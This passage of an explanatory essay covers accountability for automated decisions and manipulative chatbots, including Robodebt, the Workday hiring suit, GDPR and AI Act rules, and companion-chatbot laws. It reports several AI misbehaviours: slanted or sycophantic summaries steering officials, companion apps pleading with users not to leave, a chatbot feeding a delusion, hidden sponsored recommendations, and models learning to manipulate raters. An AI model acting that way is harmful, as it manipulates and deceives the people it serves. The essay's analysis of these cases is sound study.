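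US product liability is mostly state law, so states may disagree on whether a chatbot is a product and whether a tendency it learned in training can be a defect. The most useful development on causation would be a jury verdict in a case with complete chat records, followed by an appeal over whether those records were enough to prove it. In Europe, the Court of Justice will have to decide whether a chatbot's advice counts as information or as the behaviour of a product.

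None of this will happen if the parties keep settling. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial before a verdict. A similar agreement with OpenAI might make ChatGPT safer within months, but courts would still not have decided what a company owes someone like Omar.

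## Who answers for automated decisions about people

Omar and Dana can show a court what a chatbot wrote to them. But when the shop's software rejected Dana's application to pay in instalments, she got only a message that it had been unsuccessful. To hold anyone accountable, she would have to learn that software had made the decision, get the reasons, contest them before someone able to change the result, and obtain a remedy.

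A failure at any of these steps can end the matter. If Dana assumes that a clerk read her application, she won't ask about software. If she learns that her credit score was too low but not why, she can't point out that the missed payment on her record belongs to a previous tenant. A complaints officer who sees only the same score will probably confirm the refusal. Even if Dana wins, the software may keep making the same mistake about other people.

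### How Robodebt worked

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied an annual figure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software spread this figure evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

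Suppose Ruth earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported earning nothing while she was on benefits. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore counted A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was out of work. The agency asked her to prove otherwise and demanded repayment if she didn't. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have needed payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

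The Robodebt scheme reversed the usual burden of proof and counted silence against people. In a pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*. The planners had assumed far more would respond. As in retirement plans, the default took effect for people who did nothing, but here it left them with a debt.

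Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, reports in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts.

### Why complaints did not stop it

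The first letter mentioned a difference between two income figures and asked the recipient to confirm or update them. Someone who didn't know about averaging could easily conclude that they had made a mistake years earlier.

Many who appealed to a tribunal won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, while in 114 it accepted the method. The department did not appeal against the rulings it lost, although an appeal might have produced a binding judgment from a higher court, and it continued to average everyone else's income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch later admitted she had not read a key ruling, and said that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

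Staff complained too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. A public inquiry later found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Recipients who went to the press took a risk, because the minister in charge, Alan Tudge, used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The inquiry called this an abuse of power.

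Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The best chance to end the scheme came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined it. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, two departments "acted to deceive" the Ombudsman's office, which concluded in April that the system complied with the law. The scheme lasted until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful.

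### Who was found responsible, and who paid

The inquiry found that the proposal sent to Cabinet in 2015 concealed the averaging and falsely stated that no new legislation was needed. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had seen earlier advice that it was. The inquiry concluded that he failed to ask about the contradiction and so let Cabinet be misled.

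The Robodebt royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled other officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal court. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) notes that both had already retired.

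Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could predict its mistakes, so it was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Some of those people hid the mistakes. The problem was that the people harmed could not make anyone answer for them until a court case and a public inquiry forced the release of the documents.

Taxpayers paid for the Robodebt settlements. The government settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. It agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, after the inquiry published documents that the claimants had never seen. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion for the scheme. The government had promised that the budget package introducing the scheme would save A$1.7 billion.

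People from whom the government recovered an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving further loss, or submit evidence and ask for more. The settlement also covers people close to recipients who died by suicide, if they became mentally ill as a result. Beach wrote that no sum could ever be adequate. The individual payments may not be complete until July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

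In a similar scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay sums that ruined them. Its risk software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Bill Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, noted that the whole Dutch government resigned over the affair, while no Australian minister had been sacked. But the party of the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months after the resignation, and he stayed in office.

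### Whether the supplier of hiring software can be liable

In the private sector, one company often makes the software and another uses it. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Derek Mobley, who is over 40. He applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform made by the software company Workday and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

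American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. The judge held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could plausibly be an agent, since its customers might have delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the court partly wanted to avoid a loophole in which an employer could say it only followed the software's ranking and the supplier could say it never rejected anybody.

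In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Mobley had only a "low bar" to clear at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). HR Dive reported that Workday then argued that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that look neutral but disadvantage older people. In Bussing's view, a March 2026 order changed little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). The judge has also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

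More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Those people reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

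Workday is right that a rejection doesn't prove software caused it. But applicants can't see which features an employer has switched on, so they have to prove something that only Workday and its customers could have recorded. The data the claimants obtained also contain no ages, and their expert did not analyse age. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

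Some places have tried to close these gaps with legislation. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to cite AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires employers to tell applicants when certain hiring software will assess them, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. But when state auditors checked 32 companies that the city had reviewed, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

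### What European law offers

In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review and publish their rules for experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

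Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

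Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies could try to avoid it by having a person act on the software's output. Suppose a credit agency's software gives Dana a score of 580, and a shop clerk refuses credit to anyone below 600. The agency could say that it decided nothing, and the shop could say that a human made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German credit agency. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Dana could use Article 22 against the agency, which knows how it calculated the score.

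In 2025 the Court ruled on what explanation people are owed for automated decisions, in a case against the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the assessor had used and how. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be, for example that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the assessor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must see the information and decide how much of it she may see.

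Such an explanation, for example "We divided your annual income by 26", would have shown Ruth the mistake at once. If a model had weighed hundreds of factors, an accurate explanation might still have left her unsure whether the decision was fair.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and applies even if a human made the final decision. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Although Article 86 was not on the list of postponed provisions, it will probably be of little use before then because it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system.

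### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Adding a person to an automated process doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider its decisions. In 2017 Tudge added a manual step to Robodebt before the software could calculate a debt by averaging. The inquiry accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image. Averaging continued, and an official who checked only whether the software had divided Ruth's income correctly would have approved a debt she didn't owe.

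Reviewers who are free to disagree often follow wrong advice. In a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. The study was small and involved no real patients, but the doctors had learned that language models make mistakes and could ignore the advice.

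Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

People also followed biased AI advice in a study of hiring decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, people selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases when the recommendations were most biased. The participants weren't hiring for real jobs and lost nothing by choosing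 badly, so professional recruiters might do better.

Some evidence on officials is more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and did not find that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. This is only partly reassuring, because people may also trust experts too much. One of the experiments tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made them unusually wary.

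Human review can still be useful. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Review is therefore most promising when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. For example, an official who phones Ruth and learns when she lost her job can correct the debt, but probably couldn't do so from the software's figures alone.

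Reviewers also need permission to disagree, and more time than the nurse had to approve 400 chatbot replies. If managers ask for a written justification only when reviewers overrule the software, agreeing is easier, and the reviewers may become moral crumple zones, as the nurse did.

### When a chatbot advises the reviewer

A chatbot can influence a reviewer more subtly than a score can. Suppose Ruth appeals, and an official asks a chatbot to summarise 90 pages of payslips, bank statements and letters. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it begins with four fortnights for which she has no payslips, mentions her former employer's letter only in the last line, and suggests upholding the debt. The official reads it, opens two of the documents and signs.

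Officially, a human decided Ruth's case, but the chatbot shaped what the official noticed. If its system prompt included an instruction to "protect public money", the agency's hidden aim affects every appeal. The slant could also come from training, or from sycophancy towards an official who said at the start that the claim looked doubtful.

In the experiments described earlier, chatbots with hidden aims changed people's choices about their own purchases and problems. People deciding about someone else might be harder to steer, because professional duties require them to look at both sides, or easier, because they don't suffer from their mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same files with summaries slanted in opposite directions.

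Disclosure would also have to reach Ruth, who never sees a warning on the official's screen. To contest the decision properly, she would need the summary, the instructions behind it and a record of which documents the official opened. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* might help her, since an official who draws strongly on a chatbot's recommendation is much like a lender who draws strongly on a score. But that case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and a court might treat a summary differently.

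One simple precaution is to have the official read the main documents and write down a provisional view before seeing the chatbot's advice. This uses up some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save, but that seems worthwhile for a decision that could put someone in debt for years.

### The case for automation, and how to test oversight

Human decisions can be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Software that applies one rule to everybody would at least remove that variation. It can also pay a benefit in seconds to someone who can't wait six weeks for an official to open the file.

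Software is also easier to test than a recruiter. An auditor can change an applicant's age from 58 to 38, leave everything else the same and see whether the ranking changes. A recruiter can't repeat an interview without remembering the first one. This is a good argument for automation if outsiders can run such tests and the company keeps the data they need. So far, that hasn't been the case for the claimants against Workday.

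Consistency and speed also spread mistakes. Robodebt applied the same bad assumption to everyone it assessed. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 the software was sending about 20,000 letters a week. A sensible compromise for benefits is to let software approve clear cases and leave refusals and debts to people. Some wrong payments would get through, but the state can absorb those more easily than Ruth can absorb a mistaken debt.

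Where people do review the software's decisions, how often they overrule it is a poor measure of whether they improve those decisions. Two reviewers could each check 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and each overturn 60. One might have corrected 60 wrong refusals, while the other reversed 60 correct ones.

| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 50 | 6 |
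| Correct refusals overturned | 10 | 54 |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 60 | 148 |

The first reviewer removes 40% of the errors, while the second leaves the applicants' files worse than the software did. An agency can tell them apart by adding files with known answers to their ordinary work. It could also have experienced officials decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the software's recommendation, and compare their decisions with the regular reviewers'. If the regular reviewers miss most of the planted errors, or agree with the software far more often than the independent officials do, the oversight isn't working.

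Planted errors wouldn't have exposed Robodebt if the people who wrote the answers had also thought income averaging was valid. An outside body would have to choose the test cases and publish the results. It should also check what happens after someone wins an appeal. If a tribunal rejects the method used against Ruth, the agency should find everyone else it assessed the same way, stop collecting from them and correct their debts without waiting for them to complain.

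## What the law and the companies' own rules forbid

Some laws forbid manipulation before anyone is hurt, whereas appeals and lawsuits help people only after something has gone wrong. The broadest of these laws is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems, whoever their users are. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation.

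### What an authority has to prove

Article 5(1)(a) bans companies from supplying or using an AI system that employs subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only when three further conditions are met. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

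The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. On the Commission's reading, a technique is manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if they notice it but can't resist its effect. No human has to intend the manipulation, because a system can learn such techniques from its training data or from people's ratings, so an authority doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot can have intentions. The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the company took suitable precautions, but it is hard to say when behaviour learned in training is incidental.

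The distortion must be substantial, but an authority can act before it happens if the technique is likely to cause it. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react. If a system tailors its manipulation, they can ask how a particular person would react instead. That test fits an assistant that has inferred that Dana is nervous about her job.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission adds that the effect on each individual must be significant. If a hidden hint led 100,000 shoppers to spend an extra $110 each, they would spend $11 million more in total, but probably none of them would have suffered significant harm. This is a serious weakness in the ban for people who worry mainly about a company's power over millions of users.

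Unlike Article 5(1)(a), Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require an authority to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed choice, because a child or a person with a cognitive disability may already find it harder to make one. Debt and temporary unemployment can count as vulnerabilities, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a).

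### Three chatbots under Article 5

Suppose a manufacturer pays Dana's shop to promote the $230 headphones, and the assistant hides the payment and makes its remark about serious careers. The table compares this case with a companion app that pleads with an adult not to leave, and a chatbot that keeps telling a frightened man that his neighbours are watching him.

| | Paid recommendation | Pleading companion | Fed delusion |
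|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Probably | Disputable |
| Distorted behaviour and impaired decision | Possibly | Possibly | Likely, if he acts on the belief |
| Significant harm | Very unlikely | Only if something like dependency follows | Likely in severe cases |
| Does the ban apply? | Almost certainly not | Usually not | Only with good evidence on technique and cause |

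Dana's case fails because overpaying for working headphones isn't serious enough. The result could be different in the test by Maier and colleagues, where chatbots promoted payday loans to a user in financial distress. The Commission's examples of illegal exploitation include an algorithm that targets desperate people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

In the Commission's examples, a companion app could break the law if it makes people emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, but doesn't if it uses a human-like personality to be more engaging without making serious harm likely. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds, which is a nuisance rather than a significant harm. To find significant harm, an authority would need to know what months of such farewells do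 to people's sleep and friendships. The case for a violation is stronger with children, because the Commission's examples of harmful exploitation include systems that foster unhealthy attachment and manipulate how long a child stays.

The delusion case involves the worst harm but the least obvious technique, because the man brought the suspicion himself and the chatbot agreed with it. Under the guidelines, a chatbot that incidentally states something false might not count as using a deceptive technique, particularly if the company warned users and built in safeguards. That excuse is weaker for a product meant for health care. It is also weaker if the developer trained the chatbot on users' approval, since the Commission mentions that systems can learn to manipulate the people who rate them.

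Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Krook thinks it would be very hard to show that Eliza "purposefully" manipulated him, because the company wanted his attention and his death did not serve that aim. The Commission's guidelines reduce this obstacle, since under them a system can use a manipulative technique that nobody intended. They do less about Krook's other difficulty, that an authority would struggle to attribute the man's death to the chatbot because he was already in despair.

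Krook compares the case with that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died after algorithms recommended large amounts of self-harm content to her. A coroner found that the content had contributed to her death. The inquest shows that an official can trace a death to an accumulation of material, even when no single item would explain it. However, a British inquest doesn't bind European authorities or apply the test in Article 5.

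### A ban on harm and an ethics of respect

The Commission says the ban should protect people from AI that reduces them to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This is close to Renzo's complaint about manipulation, but the law also requires significant harm, which Renzo's view does not. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health is greater. Renzo's objection to well-meant manipulation would still apply.

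There is good reason for the law to be more lenient than ethics. A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe. Without a harm requirement, authorities would have to decide whether thousands of ordinary sales messages bypass people's reasoning, even though philosophers disagree about what that means. This justifies reserving the largest fines for serious harm, but Dana may still have a legitimate complaint.

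Older consumer law covers some of what Article 5 leaves out. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. It prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise take, and accurate information can count as misleading if a seller presents it deceptively. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so the directive could also cover the pleading companion. It is of little help to Leo, whose chatbot turned him against his sister, because falling out with a relative isn't a commercial decision.

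### Who enforces the ban

National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Commission expects a developer to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation and to prohibit manipulative uses in its contracts. A deployer must not bypass those safeguards. If Dana's shop had steered her into serious debt, an authority could therefore ask both what the shop had instructed the assistant to do and why the model had followed those instructions.

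Other laws may be easier to use than bans on manipulation. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly because of inadequate age checks. A regulator can test an age check in minutes and doesn't have to prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone.

The AI Act deals separately with society-wide manipulation. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. Developers can show that they have done so by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code defines harmful manipulation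 as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must test whether their models can do this, decide how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the Commission's AI Office.

The code is better suited to protecting voters from manipulation than shoppers. A developer might find that its model could sway voters and add protections against political campaigns, but the shop could still write its line about the $230 headphones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying obligations. A company that doesn't sign the code still has those obligations, but must show another way that it meets them.

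### What Europe may add

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Article 10 would not require significant harm. A blacklist would name designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. In cases that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law entered into force.

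This could help Dana if "interface" includes what an assistant writes as well as the buttons around it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but say that parts of the text need clarification, and they leave open how well it would protect people who use AI agents. The option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog could not find that ban in the proposal's article on personalised advertising.

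Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much to users. One of the proposal's measures is an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). People tend to keep a product's default settings, so the switch would protect far more of them if companies had to leave those features off until a user turned them on.

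A second proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, deals directly with companion chatbots. Companies would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). The duty would also cover general chatbots that minors can use. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it.

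### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster. JCOTS counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 of those states had passed at least one by the end of July. Most of the bills aim to prevent emotional harm, such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on disclosure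 and suicidal users, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

Neither statute stops a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult. An app can remind Leo every three hours that it is a machine, and then say it will be heartbroken if he goes to bed. Krook doubts such reminders have much effect. People became emotionally involved with the original Eliza program in the 1960s even though they knew what it was, and in one study funded by Meta, people trusted an application more when it was labeled as using AI.

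The newest laws directly regulate how chatbots behave, though mainly with children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions. New York followed on 28 October with a law that restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, lists simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided the day before. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users leave. Brinsa adds that a company must treat every user as a child until it establishes that they are an adult, so adults may get the restricted version too.

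A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws, but it makes an exception for child safety. JCOTS says this is why several states concentrated on minors. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override state laws by passing a federal one. If Congress kept the same exception, the states' rules for adults would be more likely to be overridden than those for children.

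### What the companies tell their own models

Companies also write rules for their models, and some are stricter than the law. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". That wording applies more clearly to a habit a chatbot picked up in training than to a shop's instruction to sell its products. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency.

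Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. As a check, Claude can ask whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' interests. These rules apply whether or not anyone is harmed, so the remark about serious careers would break them even if it didn't break Article 5. Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour, though. In the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus, released shortly before the constitution, almost always failed to mention that a flight was sponsored.

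Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025, sets a danger level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A model that reaches this level needs stronger safeguards. A companion chatbot that acts hurt when a user leaves for bed would fall far below it, so the framework is more like the EU's code of practice than Anthropic's rules for conversation.

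The companies can rewrite these documents and mostly check their own compliance with them. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots, and concluded from the history of social media that voluntary commitments have largely failed to prevent harm. Still, if a company publishes a promise that its chatbot doesn't manipulate people while its own tests show otherwise, a state could sue over the promise as deceptive advertising.

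### Vague words, free speech and useful encouragement

A law against "emotional dependency" is hard for companies to obey because the term is vague. Roeingh points out that a child may return to a chatbot for comfort without being harmed, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Agreeable, human-like replies can also feel like a relationship even if nobody designed them to, but the KIDS Act proposal doesn't expressly address how companies train their models.

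Naming specific tactics, as New York does, gives companies clearer instructions, but a list can miss some. A law against feigned sadness, for example, would still allow the promise of "one more thing", the most effective tactic in the farewell experiment. The best approach would probably combine a short list of forbidden tactics with a duty to test how the chatbot responds when users try to leave, and to publish the results.

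Rules about what a chatbot may express also raise free-speech objections. When Australia's government proposed banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", critics accused it of "Orwellian" censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. US courts have yet to decide how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, but New York's restriction on personal opinions looks more vulnerable than California's limits on session time, which apply whatever the chatbot says. JCOTS advises legislators to regulate design features rather than content, which is sensible but hard to do with flattery, since a chatbot flatters people through what it says.

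The most practical objection is that a crude rule against emotional pressure could also forbid useful encouragement. A tutor that praises a discouraged child for finishing a page of fractions and a coach who urges a smoker to get through one more evening both use emotion to keep someone going. Article 5 avoids this problem by requiring significant harm. A narrower rule could avoid it by making the purpose of the encouragement the test. It could allow praise that helps a child do the work she sat down to do, and forbid pleas to stay online aimed at a user who has just decided to leave.

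Even the rule about goodbyes needs an exception. If Omar writes that he has stopped his medication, sees no point in going on and is logging off, a cheerful goodbye would be much worse than a reply that tries to keep him talking until he can reach a doctor or a crisis line. Limits on memory need an exception too. A chatbot that has no record of what a suicidal child wrote last night may fail to detect the danger this morning, so the KIDS Act proposal makes an exception for safety. But to use that exception, a company has to keep some of the child's most private messages, and someone outside the company would have to check that it uses them only for safety.
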